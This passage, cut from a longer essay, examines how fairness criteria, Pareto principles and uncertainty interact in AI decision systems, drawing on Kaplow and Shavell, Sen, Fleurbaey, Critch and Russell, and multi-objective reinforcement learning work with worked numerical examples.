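In the simulation, counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness require the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any applicant is 60%. Fairness requires this applicant's chance to equal the average chance of the people they might have been with a different race. None of those people has a chance above 60%, so all of them must have exactly 60%. If a different race could have led to any test score, everyone in the other group must have a 60% chance, and the same reasoning then applies to the applicant's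 own group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people at different rates by age but still not by test score. The argument fails if race shifts everyone's score by the same amount, since the college could then set the two groups' cut-offs apart by that amount.

These results concern the preferences of the people who run admissions, and applicants have different interests. If every applicant just wants a place and the number of places is fixed, one applicant's chance can rise only if another's falls, so even the lottery is undominated from their point of view. The theorem also leaves out any decision-maker who values causal fairness for its own sake, and one such person could end the unanimity. Nilforoshan and colleagues have a strong case against using these definitions to get more graduates and more diversity, but people who value the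 definitions for other reasons can accept the theorem and keep them.

### The general theorem

Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, prove that any ranking that values fairness for its own sake and meets a continuity condition violates the Pareto principle.

Suppose a rule gives every option x a score F(x) that depends on something besides people's utilities. Then two options, x and y, must give everyone the same utility but have different scores, say F(x) > F(y). Suppose also that everyone wants more of some good, such as money, and that F changes continuously with the amount people have. Let y⁺ be y with slightly more money for everyone. If the increase is small enough, F(y⁺) is still below F(x). But everyone prefers y⁺ to y, and y is exactly as good for them as x, so everyone prefers y⁺ to x even though the rule ranks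 x higher.

For example, suppose a rule scores each option by adding up 100 people's utilities, plus 5 points if the option is fair. If each person would gain 0.04 from the less fair option, the total gain is 4, so the rule selects the fair option even though all 100 people prefer the other. It would select the less fair option only if the average gain were above 0.05. With 1,000 people each gaining 0.04, the total gain would be 40 and the less fair option would win, so a fixed bonus matters less in a larger population. If the bonus were instead 0.05 per person, the rule would select the fair option against everyone's preference in a population of any size. A strict fairness requirement works like a bonus that no gain in welfare can outweigh.

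Continuity matters because it guarantees that everyone's gain can be made small enough for a bonus to outweigh it. If nobody's utility could change by less than 0.1, a gain for all 100 people would add at least 10 points, and a bonus of 5 would be too small. Ranking options by total utility and using fairness only to break exact ties also avoids the theorem. This satisfies strong Pareto, but a gain of a millionth of a unit to one person would outweigh any amount of unfairness, and so would an error of that size in estimating the total. Woo (2018) calls the continuity assumption problematic and proves the theorem again from a weaker assumption, ruling out methods that magnify small errors.

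One might instead let unanimous preferences override the score and use the score whenever people disagree. This respects the Pareto principle in every comparison of two options, but it can produce cyclic rankings among three options.

| Option | Fair? | Utilities of the 100 people | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Yes | 0 each | 5 |
| y | No | 0.04 each | 4 |
| z | Yes | 1 for one person, −0.02 for each of the others | 4.02 |

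Everyone prefers y to x, so y ranks above x. People disagree about the other two pairs, so those are ranked by the score, which puts x above z and z above y. Each option therefore ranks below one of the others.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 Amartya Sen described a conflict between the Pareto principle and individual rights that doesn't depend on scores or continuity. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

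| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd enjoy it, and Lewd would most like to see Prude shocked. Suppose each person has the right to decide whether they read the book. Under Prude's right, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", and under Lewd's right, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Both people prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto principle ranks them in that order. The three rankings form a cycle. If each person exercises their right, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer that Prude read it.

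Prude and Lewd could sign a contract requiring Prude to read the book and Lewd not to. This would satisfy both and involve no coercion at the start. But someone would have to check that Prude was reading it, and a society that protects private reading might refuse to enforce the contract.

The conflict also depends on counting preferences about what the other person does. Suppose we count only how each person's own reading affects their life, and assume that Prude is better off not reading and Lewd is better off reading. Then both are better off when Lewd reads than when Prude does. Welfare and rights then agree, but both conflict with what the two say they want. The drawback is that someone has to decide which preferences bear on a person's own welfare. Sher notes that Sen's result and Kaplow and Shavell's make it puzzling that generalised weights seemed to combine wider values with the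 Pareto principle.

### Giving up the value or the principle

Kaplow and Shavell conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can give independent weight to anything besides welfare. That rules out the ideas that rewards should follow merit, that punishments should fit the crime, and that policy should aim at people's capabilities instead of their utilities.

Fairness could still matter through its effects on people. If each of the 100 people in the example valued a fair procedure at 0.05, they would no longer prefer the less fair option, and the conflict would disappear. Welfarism is harder to accept when fairness makes no difference to anyone's utility. Kaplow and Shavell describe two systems of punishment that leave everyone equally well off, although punishments always fit the crime in the first and never do in the second. A welfarist has to call them equally good. Anyone who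 ranks the first system higher, and whose ranking is continuous, must also accept that it can be better even when everyone slightly prefers the second.

The opposite conclusion is that some unanimity reversals are acceptable. Hu and Chen leave room for this by allowing that a gap between groups can be objectionable in itself and that reducing it can sometimes matter more than the disadvantaged group's own welfare. The loss from a single choice may be small, since a bonus of 5 points can never lead to a choice that lowers the average utility of 100 people by more than 0.05. But an AI system makes the same kind of decision many times. After 100 choices that each lower everyone's utility by 0.04, everyone has lost 4 units for the sake of a value that none of them thought was worth that loss.

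A strict fairness requirement is riskier than a fairness bonus because it can reduce welfare by any amount. In the lending example, the regulator's limit cuts group B's approvals from 40% to 15%, and would do so even if the loans were worth ten times as much to the applicants. Someone who wants to keep fairness as a separate value should therefore state how much welfare it is worth. If the aim is only to help group B, giving its members' welfare extra weight is better than limiting the gap, because any sum with positive weights ranks a cut-off of 600 above 700.

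### Letting fairness choose the measure of welfare

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang argued in a 2003 comment that the theorem excludes less than its title implies. According to Kaplow and Shavell's reply (2004), Fleurbaey and his coauthors accept the result for a single society in which people's utility functions are given. But many theorists use "welfarism" for a stronger view, that the same function of utilities must apply in every society. The theorem rules out departures from this view only with further assumptions.

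Suppose a planner must choose between giving Ann and Ben utilities of (2, 8) or (4, 5). In one society, Ben owes his advantage to inherited wealth, so the planner gives Ann a weight of 3 and Ben a weight of 1. The weighted sums are 14 and 17, and the planner chooses (4, 5). In another society, Ben's advantage comes from his own work, so the planner weights them equally. The sums are then 10 and 9, and the planner chooses (2, 8). The planner chooses differently in the two societies even though the utilities are the same, and neither choice overrides a unanimous preference.

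Kaplow and Shavell accept this point but consider it irrelevant to the views they are targeting. They argue that people who think punishments should fit crimes want this principle to affect choices within their own society, and would not be satisfied if their society were purely welfarist but used a different welfare function from its neighbours. Kaplow and Shavell also think that most philosophers who hold such views would, on reflection, accept the further assumptions. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which values the theorem was meant to exclude. People whose idea of fairness concerns who has the stronger claim to receive help, rather than how an outcome came about, may still be able to avoid its conclusion.

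In Fleurbaey and Maniquet's approach to taxes, fairness determines how to measure each person's welfare. The measure must always agree with the person's own preferences, and the planner gives priority to whoever is worse off by that measure. One such measure is the equivalent wage, the hourly wage at which a person, free to choose their hours and with no other income, would be exactly as well off as they are now.

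Suppose h hours of work are as bad for someone as losing h²/(2a) in money, where a is larger for people who mind work less. At a wage of w, the person works a·w hours and has a utility of a·w²/2.

| Person | Wage | a | Utility | Equivalent wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Cara | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The utility column could also serve as the measure, since it equals the money that would make each person as well off without working. By that measure Ben is worst off and should get the next grant. By equivalent wages the grant should go to Cara, who has the same utility as Ann only because she works twice as many hours at half the wage. Ben has the same wage as Ann and differs from her only in how much he dislikes work. The equivalent wage suits someone who thinks society should compensate people for low pay but not for disliking work.

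Either measure keeps the Pareto principle. A grant of 1 raises Cara's utility from 2 to 3 and her equivalent wage from 1 to about 1.22, and each person's utility and equivalent wage always rise together. Maximin and leximin therefore meet the same Pareto conditions when applied to these wages as to utilities. But the planner needs to know how people would choose at wages nobody offers them, not only how they rank the available policies.

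The method cannot give weight to a right or a fair procedure that makes no difference to anyone's welfare, because it ranks two options equally whenever they are equally good for everyone. A lender can use it to favour applicants with fewer opportunities, but it cannot represent the view that a refusal based on race is wrong even when it harms nobody.

### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would question whether this dispute should start from preferences, since they think that preferences leave out the values and reasons behind them. They propose that an AI system instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards.

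Prude would rather read the book than let Lewd read it, but only to keep it from Lewd. An objective built from preferences counts this preference the same as a wish to read, whatever the reason behind it. An assistant meant to help people choose their own books could ignore Prude's wish to control Lewd's reading without first deciding whether it was part of Prude's welfare.

On this proposal, unanimity matters when people choose a standard, but the system need not follow it in every later decision. Suppose a lender's 100 customers agree that it should never use race, because they expect exceptions to invite abuse, and each expects to be better off under the standard overall. A case might still arise where all of them would gain 0.04 from an exception. By keeping to the standard, the lender would override their preference in that case but respect their preference about how it should operate.

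This gives people a reason to accept the loss, which a fairness bonus does not. But the reason holds only if exceptions weaken the standard. If the lender could make this exception without weakening it, the customers would agree to the exception as well, and anyone who still opposed it would again be putting fairness ahead of what everyone prefers.

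## Maximising expected fairness when outcomes are uncertain

The lender's customers agree on a standard before they know which cases will arise, so they are agreeing to a gamble. An AI system that allocates help over many months also must choose before anyone knows how each person will fare. When outcomes are uncertain, the Pareto principle has two versions. Ex ante Pareto requires x to rank above y if everyone expects more utility from x. Ex post Pareto requires this only if everyone ends up better off under x whatever happens. Ex ante Pareto is more demanding, because everyone can expect to gain from a gamble that is certain to leave one of them worse off.

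Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, study such choices in reinforcement learning. Each stakeholder has a reward function, and the system learns a policy that maximises some welfare function of their total rewards, which we can treat as utilities. The welfare functions are power means:

f(u, p) = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the average. A lower p gives more priority to the worse off. Here p = 0 stands for the geometric mean and p = −∞ for the minimum.

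The same policy can turn out differently each time it runs, so the system also has to average over what might happen. It can do this after applying the welfare function or before:

expected welfare = E[f(u₁, …, uₙ)]

welfare of expectations = f(E[u₁], …, E[uₙ])

The two are equal when p = 1. By Harsanyi's theorem, a system can maximise a function's expected value without violating ex ante Pareto only if the function is a weighted sum.

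### When expected welfare overrides a shared preference

The two objectives rank the options differently in Ann and Ben's earlier choice between a sure 4 each and a coin toss for 10. If we divide every number by 10, the sure option gives (0.4, 0.4) and the toss gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

| Measure | Coin toss | Sure option | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected utility | 0.5 | 0.4 | Coin toss |
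| Expected minimum | 0 | 0.4 | Sure option |
| Minimum of expectations | 0.5 | 0.4 | Coin toss |

As before, the expected minimum produces a unanimity reversal, while the minimum of expectations avoids it. (Kim and colleagues require positive rewards, but replacing 0 with 0.01 would not change any of these choices.)

Milder priority for the worse off makes the reversal rarer, but for any p below 1, some sure option still produces it. With p = 0.5, each result of the toss scores 0.25, so the sure option still scores higher. The toss scores higher than that option once p is above about 0.76. But even with p = 0.9, the toss scores only 0.46, and the system would reject it for a sure 0.48 each.

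Expected welfare still satisfies ex post Pareto. If everyone ends up better off in every outcome, the power mean is higher in every outcome, so its average is higher too. The coin toss is not a counterexample, because someone ends up with less than 0.4 whichever way the coin lands.

Expected welfare also ranks options as people themselves do when they share a risk equally. Suppose the coin gives both people 1 or both 0. The power mean of two equal utilities is that same utility, so the toss scores 0.5 for every p, which is more than the sure option scores. This result depends on the outer power, 1/p. A designer who maximised the expected sum of square roots instead would score the toss at 1 and the sure option at about 1.26. The system would refuse a risk that both people want and that cannot make them unequal. For the welfare of expectations, leaving out the outer power doesn't change the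 ranking when p is positive, because the system applies that power last and it preserves order.

### Flipping the coin again

The welfare of expectations satisfies ex ante Pareto, since a power mean rises when everyone's expectation rises. It also fits a view about fairness that Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, used against Harsanyi. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, retell his example, in which a government has one indivisible good and two identical people who want it. The government can give the good to the first person or toss a coin. Expected welfare ranks these equally, because exactly one person gets the good either way. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance, and the minimum of expectations also favours it, by 0.5 to 0. Epstein and Segal also quote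 a judge who held, after a shipwreck in 1841, that the people put out of an overloaded longboat should have been chosen by lot.

One problem is that the objective can rank an option higher even though it ranks every possible result of that option lower. Judged by the minimum, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worse than (0.4, 0.4), yet a coin toss between them ranks higher because it gives each person an expected utility of 0.5. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2010) gives a larger example, in which a change in climate will either help the extreme latitudes and hurt the low ones, or do the reverse. Both scenarios lead to a much worse distribution of well-being than no change. If nobody's expected utility falls, a welfare function applied to expected utilities still counts the change as harmless.

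Another problem arises after the coin toss. Suppose Ann wins the indivisible good, but the government has not yet handed it over. The expectations are now (1, 0), with a minimum of 0, and another toss would raise the minimum to 0.5. A system that reapplied its objective after each toss would therefore keep tossing and never hand over the good.

Replanning can also leave both people with less than they would otherwise expect. In another example from Epstein and Segal, a coin toss decides who gets an indivisible unit of health, worth 10. There are also two units of money to divide. One unit is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3.

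| Plan for the money | If Ann wins | If Ben wins | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit each | (12, 2) | (2, 12) | (7, 7) |
| Both units to the loser | (10, 3) | (3, 10) | (6.5, 6.5) |

Before the toss, maximising the minimum of expectations means giving each person one unit. After Ann wins, the same objective means giving both units to Ben, because that raises the minimum from 2 to 3. If the system always replans like this, each person expects 6.5 instead of 7, so applying the objective a second time produces a unanimity reversal, which the objective was supposed to rule out.

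A plain sum of utilities ranks the options the same way before and after the toss, with a total of 14 for one unit each and 13 for the alternative. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves that a rule for choosing one allocation of utilities from a set of possible ones must be utilitarian if it is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition. Linearity means that people's expected utilities are the same whether society applies the rule before or after the uncertainty resolves. A weaker condition, concavity, allows early planning to help people but not to hurt them. Together with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. A designer who wants to favour the worse off therefore has to decide when the system evaluates outcomes as well as which welfare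 function it uses.

Epstein and Segal's solution is to let the evaluation depend on the past. They start from a society that strictly prefers a toss between two equally good options whenever some people prefer one and some the other. If it also meets strong Pareto, continuity and a symmetry condition, they prove that its welfare function must be quadratic in expected utilities. For two people, the product is an example. In the case of health and money, their updated score after Ann wins is

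u_Ann · u_Ben + 12u_Ann + 2u_Ben

The 12 and the 2 are what Ben and Ann would have had if Ben had won. The original plan scores 172 and the switch scores 156, so society keeps to the plan. The same method stops the repeated tosses, because it includes the chance the loser has already had.

This makes the objective consistent, but someone has to decide which past chances count. Harsanyi objected that people already get their genes and circumstances through a natural lottery, and asked why an official lottery should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that after the natural lottery, another one may even reduce welfare. Their model doesn't specify when the history starts or what weights people have then. A clinic that counted chances from birth could treat a patient with a genetic disease as someone who has had a fair chance and lost, which seems a poor reason to give that patient less.

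A system that learns one policy at the start and then follows it never faces the second toss. The problem returns if engineers retrain it halfway through on the remaining choices.

### Preferences based on ignorance

Fleurbaey thinks that a planner may override ex ante preferences of this kind. In his example, a coin toss gives Ann and Bob either (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the alternative gives them 2 each for certain. Both expect 2 either way, so they are indifferent. But the planner already knows that the toss will leave one of them with 4 and the other with 0, though not who will get which. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, one would want the toss and the other would oppose it. Fleurbaey argues that informed preferences normally take precedence over preferences based on ignorance. A planner who chooses (2, 2) gives priority to the informed preference of whoever would have lost the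 toss.

The argument also applies to the toss that both people strictly prefer. One of them will lose 0.4 from the toss, and agrees to it only because they don't know they will be the loser.

This argument is good if the aim is to respect what people will want once they know the result. It is weaker if the objection is that Ann and Bob are ignorant, because they needn't be mistaken about anything. They can know that one of them will end up with nothing and still want the toss. Fleurbaey rejects the reply that people who accept a risk are responsible for the result, arguing that they can choose which gamble to take but not how lucky they are, so responsibility gives no reason to ignore bad luck.

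Fleurbaey would still respect some preferences about risk. He thinks the planner should follow people's expected utilities when everyone is sure to end up equal, because one person's gain then can't hide another's loss. He also requires the planner to rank one option above another if it gives a better result whatever happens. Together with continuity and the Pareto principle for riskless options, these requirements imply that the planner must maximise the expected value of the *equally distributed equivalent*, the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. The power mean is an equally distributed equivalent, so maximising its expected value meets Fleurbaey's requirements.

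Suppose one hazard is certain to kill exactly one of two people, while another has an even chance of killing both and otherwise kills nobody. Each person's risk of death is 50% either way. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected minimum is 0 for the first hazard and 0.5 for the second, so a system that maximises it prefers the risk of losing everyone. Fleurbaey accepts this, and thinks the usual fear of catastrophe comes from concern for later generations, whom the planner should include in the calculation anyway. That will not satisfy someone who thinks losing everybody is worse in itself.

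Some welfare functions override fewer preferences than others. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses generalised Gini functions, which weight people by rank, with the largest weight on the worst off. Fleurbaey proves that functions with positive rank weights, applied after the uncertainty resolves, respect ex ante preferences whenever the risk cannot change who is ahead of whom. Power means don't always respect those preferences. Suppose a fair coin toss gives Ann and Ben either (20, 0) or (4, 4), while a sure option gives them (11, 1.9). Both expect more from the toss, which gives them (12, 2) on average, and Ann never falls behind Ben. The toss also has the higher expected minimum, at 2 against 1.9, but its expected geometric mean, a power mean, is only 2, against about 4.6 for the sure option.

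The hardest case for Fleurbaey's view involves people whom the risk does not affect. Suppose Ben has a utility of 2 whatever happens, while Ann can have either a sure 2 or a coin toss between 4.1 and 0.1. Ann's expected utility from the toss is 2.1, and nobody knows in advance whether she will end up better or worse off than Ben. Yet the toss lowers the expected minimum from 2 to 1.05, so the system rejects it. If Ben had 5 instead, the system would accept the toss, because the minimum would always be Ann's own utility. Whether Ann may take the risk therefore depends on how well off Ben is, even though the risk does not affect him. If the planner counts past generations, it can also depend on how well off people now dead were.

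A planner who respects such choices cannot also favour equality. Compare three options:

- **Ann's risk:** Ann gets 4.1 or 0.1, and Ben gets 2.
- **Safety:** both get 2.
- **Shared risk:** both get 2.9 or both get 0.9.

Ann's risk is better than safety, because she gains on average and Ben is unaffected. Safety is better than the shared risk, which gives each of them only 1.9 on average. If the coin lands heads, the shared risk gives them 2.9 each, while Ann's risk gives her 4.1 and Ben 2. If it lands tails, the shared risk gives them 0.9 each, while Ann's risk gives her 0.1 and Ben 2. A planner who cares enough about equality prefers the shared risk in both cases and so must rank it above Ann's risk, which makes the three rankings a cycle. Fleurbaey proves that only weighted sums avoid this kind of conflict in general. He calls it a serious challenge to his own approach, though he thinks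 it can be reasonable to worry about later generations falling below their ancestors.

### What recent systems maximise

Kim and colleagues base the choice of objective on how often a policy runs. They consider expected welfare suitable for a single run, and the welfare of expectations for a policy that runs many times while rewards accumulate. Their main text doesn't discuss the conflict with ex ante Pareto.

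The advice about repetition is sound if the same people are present in every run. Suppose Ann and Ben face the toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) 100 times. The expected minimum of their totals is about 46, while the sure option would give them 40 each, so the tosses now score higher on both objectives. This is already true with 16 tosses. But if each toss involves a different pair, half the people end up with nothing however many tosses there are. Repetition then gives no reason to prefer the welfare of expectations.

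The experiments are not obviously consistent with the advice. One simulates aid to 12 clusters of neighbourhoods after a natural disaster, and maximises the welfare of expectations, although a neighbourhood might go through only one such disaster. Another simulates a taxi serving four routes, and maximises expected welfare, although a taxi works every day. A third uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health messages to mothers and has health workers call a limited number of them each week. It maximises the welfare of expectations, with reward functions that prioritise different social groups, although mothers who never get a call may gain little from their group doing well on average.

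Other systems also differ in whether they maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected rewards. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) maximises expected welfare, with a separate reward for each user. It lists Pareto optimality among the minimal requirements for a welfare function, but when the system maximises the function's expectation, meeting that requirement guarantees only ex post Pareto. *FairDICE* (2025) maximises Σ uᵢ(Jᵢ), where Jᵢ is the expected total reward on objective i and uᵢ is a concave function such as the logarithm. Because this is a welfare of expected rewards, it satisfies ex ante Pareto if each uᵢ is increasing.

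A designer who is unsure which objective to use could compare the policies each one recommends. Kim and colleagues' main algorithm does something similar for p, by finding a small set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every value. In the health experiment, a single policy achieved at least 92% of the best score at every p they checked, and seven policies achieved almost 100%. The designer has to choose between expected welfare and the welfare of expectations before running the algorithm, so the set shows how the choice of p matters but not how the choice between these objectives does. Running the algorithm once with each objective would show whether that choice matters for the policies available.

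## Stakeholders with different beliefs or different patience

In the gambles so far, everyone agreed on the odds, but people who share an AI system may disagree about what will happen. If they do, a planner who maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed positive weights can override a preference they all hold.

Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, and nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. The robot could split the cake evenly, or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

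| Who evaluates | Probability of red | Even split | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Planner with equal weights | 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but the planner chooses the split, which is a unanimity reversal ex ante. The pooled probability of 0.5 doesn't cause this, because the bet always gives one person a whole cake and the other nothing, so it scores 1 at any probability. Different weights don't help either. A planner who counts Alice three times as much as Bob gives her 90% of the cake whatever its colour. The colour doesn't affect what a share is worth to anyone, so a planner with fixed weights and a single probability has no reason to make the shares depend on it.

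### Why no single probability works

Two simpler bets show how general the problem is. Suppose a planner puts positive weights on Alice and Bob and uses a probability p for red. The first bet affects only Alice, who gains 1 unit of utility if the cake is red and loses 4 if it is green. She expects to gain 0.5, so strong Pareto requires the planner to approve, but the planner approves only if p is above 0.8. The second bet is the mirror image for Bob, who gains 1 if the cake is green and loses 4 if it is red. The planner approves it only if p is below 0.2, so no probability lets the planner approve both bets, as strong Pareto requires.

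Weak Pareto doesn't apply to these bets, because one person is indifferent, but it applies if each bet also gives the indifferent person a tiny gain. The planner can then satisfy weak Pareto only by giving Alice or Bob zero weight and adopting the other's probability.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) and Mongin (1995) published impossibility theorems of this kind. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) restates the 1995 result informally. Suppose everyone, including the planner, maximises expected utility using their own probabilities, and people disagree about both probabilities and outcomes. Strong Pareto then leads to a contradiction, while weak Pareto leads to a form of dictatorship in which the planner copies one person's probabilities or one person's utilities.

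If people are less sure of their probabilities, the conflict can disappear, but only if the ranges they consider possible overlap. Otherwise the planner again has to ignore someone. Suppose Alice thinks only that the chance of red is between 0.5 and 0.9, and prefers an option only if it is better at every probability in that range. She no longer prefers the bet to the split, because at 0.5 the bet is worth less to her. If Bob's range is 0.1 to 0.5, a planner can use 0.5, the only probability both accept, without overriding either of them.

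Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that when people find some probabilities more plausible than others, the planner must give somebody a weight of zero unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. This is true even if their ranges of probabilities overlap. If Alice considers 0.51 most plausible and Bob considers 0.50 most plausible, the planner must ignore one of them, however similar their views are otherwise. The result holds even when the planner can leave options unranked and rank them intransitively.

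### Weights that follow predictions

The cake example comes from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), which studies a system that acts over time for several principals, the people or organisations it serves. In that version, half a cake is worth 20 to a principal and a whole one 30, so each principal expects 27 from the bet and 20 from the split. Critch and Russell prove that no policy that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities after seeing the cake can give both principals 27.

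Their solution does without a single probability. The system judges each principal's prospects by that principal's own beliefs and maximises

w_A · E_A[u_A] + w_B · E_B[u_B]

where E_A is an average by Alice's probabilities and E_B an average by Bob's. As with the lotteries discussed earlier, if the system can randomise between policies, every policy that is Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs maximises a sum like this for some choice of weights.

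Let x be Alice's share if the cake is red and y her share if it is green. With equal starting weights, the sum has one part for each colour:

- Red: 0.9√x + 0.1√(1 − x)
- Green: 0.1√y + 0.9√(1 − y)

The robot can maximise each part separately. When it sees a red cake, it therefore acts like a planner who gives Alice nine times Bob's weight, although their weights were equal before the observation. With square-root utility, Alice gets 81/82 (about 99%) of a red cake, and Bob gets the same share of a green one. Each has an expected utility of 0.906, slightly more than from the all-or-nothing bet.

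In general, a principal's weight after a series of observations is

starting weight × the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to those observations

If the principals share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal and the ratio of the weights never changes. Harsanyi's theorem covers this case.

The weights change in the same way as probabilities under Bayes' rule. The system acts as if either Alice or Bob were right about everything, including what is worth having, and it were finding out which. This goes further than learning whose predictions to trust. Suppose there are several cakes, Alice and Bob each think the cakes' colours are independent, and a planner starts with equal confidence in their beliefs. After one red cake, the planner should think the next is red with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. An ordinary planner would update this probability but still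 count Alice's and Bob's interests equally, whereas Critch and Russell's policy also gives Alice more cake.

Small disagreements have large effects if they last. Suppose Alice gives each cake a 60% chance of being red, Bob gives it 50%, and 60% turn out to be red. After 100 cakes, Alice's weight is about 7.5 times Bob's. After 500, it is about 24,000 times Bob's, so the system ignores him almost completely.

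Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple system of this kind and ran it on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip in the wrong direction. The system set out for goal 2. On a lake where moves never slipped, it turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Such a run is about six times as likely under the first principal's beliefs as under the second's. On a lake where moves could slip, the first move slipped. The first principal had given this a probability of zero, so that principal's weight fell to zero and could not recover.

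Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each step. On the lake without slips, the second principal's stayed high until the system turned, then fell sharply. On the other lake, the first principal knew after one move that the system would never reach goal 1. Desai and colleagues point out that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

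### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin thinks a planner has no duty to follow this sort of agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity. His example is a small, poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group thinks the bridge will bring in so many foreign goods and people that the old way of life will disappear, and looks forward to this. The other group loves the old way of life and thinks the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Both groups want the bridge, but each would oppose it if they shared the other's beliefs about its effects.

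Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that a bare preference is not a reason. A planner who relies only on what people supply has to use their reasons. Here those reasons conflict, and the Pareto principle provides no way to decide between them. The planner may still build the bridge, but cannot justify it by saying that everyone wants it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with a duel. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5. Both prefer to fight if each thinks his chance of winning is at least 85%. If they fight, their utilities sum to −4 whoever wins. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society can't cite the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, though they don't claim that society should forbid it.

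They replace the usual Pareto condition with a weaker one, which says that if everyone agrees on the probabilities of two options' outcomes and is indifferent between the options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. Further conditions are needed to make the weights positive.

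The condition applies only to gambles with agreed odds, but it also determines how society forms its beliefs. If everyone gives an event a 50% chance, everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. Gilboa and colleagues extend this reasoning to show that society's probability for any event is a linear function of people's probabilities for it.

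The planner in the table, who uses equal weights and a pooled probability of 0.5, meets this condition. Alice and Bob disagree about the chance of red, so the condition doesn't apply to their bet, and the planner can choose the split.

Mongin would also discount some agreements between people who share the same beliefs about the facts. In a second version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but both think the bridge is worth having overall. Mongin says this agreement doesn't bind the planner either.

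This argument seems too broad. A baker sells a loaf for the money and a customer buys it for the bread, and their different reasons are no objection to the sale. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) explain that beliefs are a special case because, unlike tastes, they can be wrong. If two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They therefore count one option as dominating another only if everyone prefers it and some single belief could justify everyone's preference.

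The cake bet fails this test. Alice gains from it on average only if the chance of red is above 0.71, and Bob only if it is below 0.29. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of them would do better with the split. But if the bet is already in force and Alice and Bob are each only 60% sure of winning, both would prefer to split the cake. They would also both prefer the split if they agreed that the chance of red was 50%, so the test counts their agreement even though their beliefs differ.

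Other economists restrict the Pareto principle differently. Billot and Qu (2021), in *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, count only agreements that hold up under beliefs society considers reasonable. An older school keeps only ex post Pareto, which applies to final outcomes. Mongin objects that this leaves open which probabilities the planner should use. He also repeats other critics' point that no outcome is really final, since even a share of cake, for instance, is a gamble on how the cake will taste.

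Even people with the same range of beliefs can agree spuriously, as Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) points out. If Alice and Bob both think the chance of red is between 0.2 and 0.8, Alice can defend the bet by citing 0.8 and Bob by citing 0.2. Kurata and Nakamura avoid an impossibility result by restricting one of their Pareto conditions to choices on which people's tastes agree.

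### When the planner knows more

Averaging people's beliefs can discard information, as Mongin illustrates with an urn. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling the other, and both happen to draw white. Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even, because that would require Bob to have drawn white too. Bob thinks the same. Averaging their probabilities also gives 10%, but a planner who knows the set-up can work out from their answers that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

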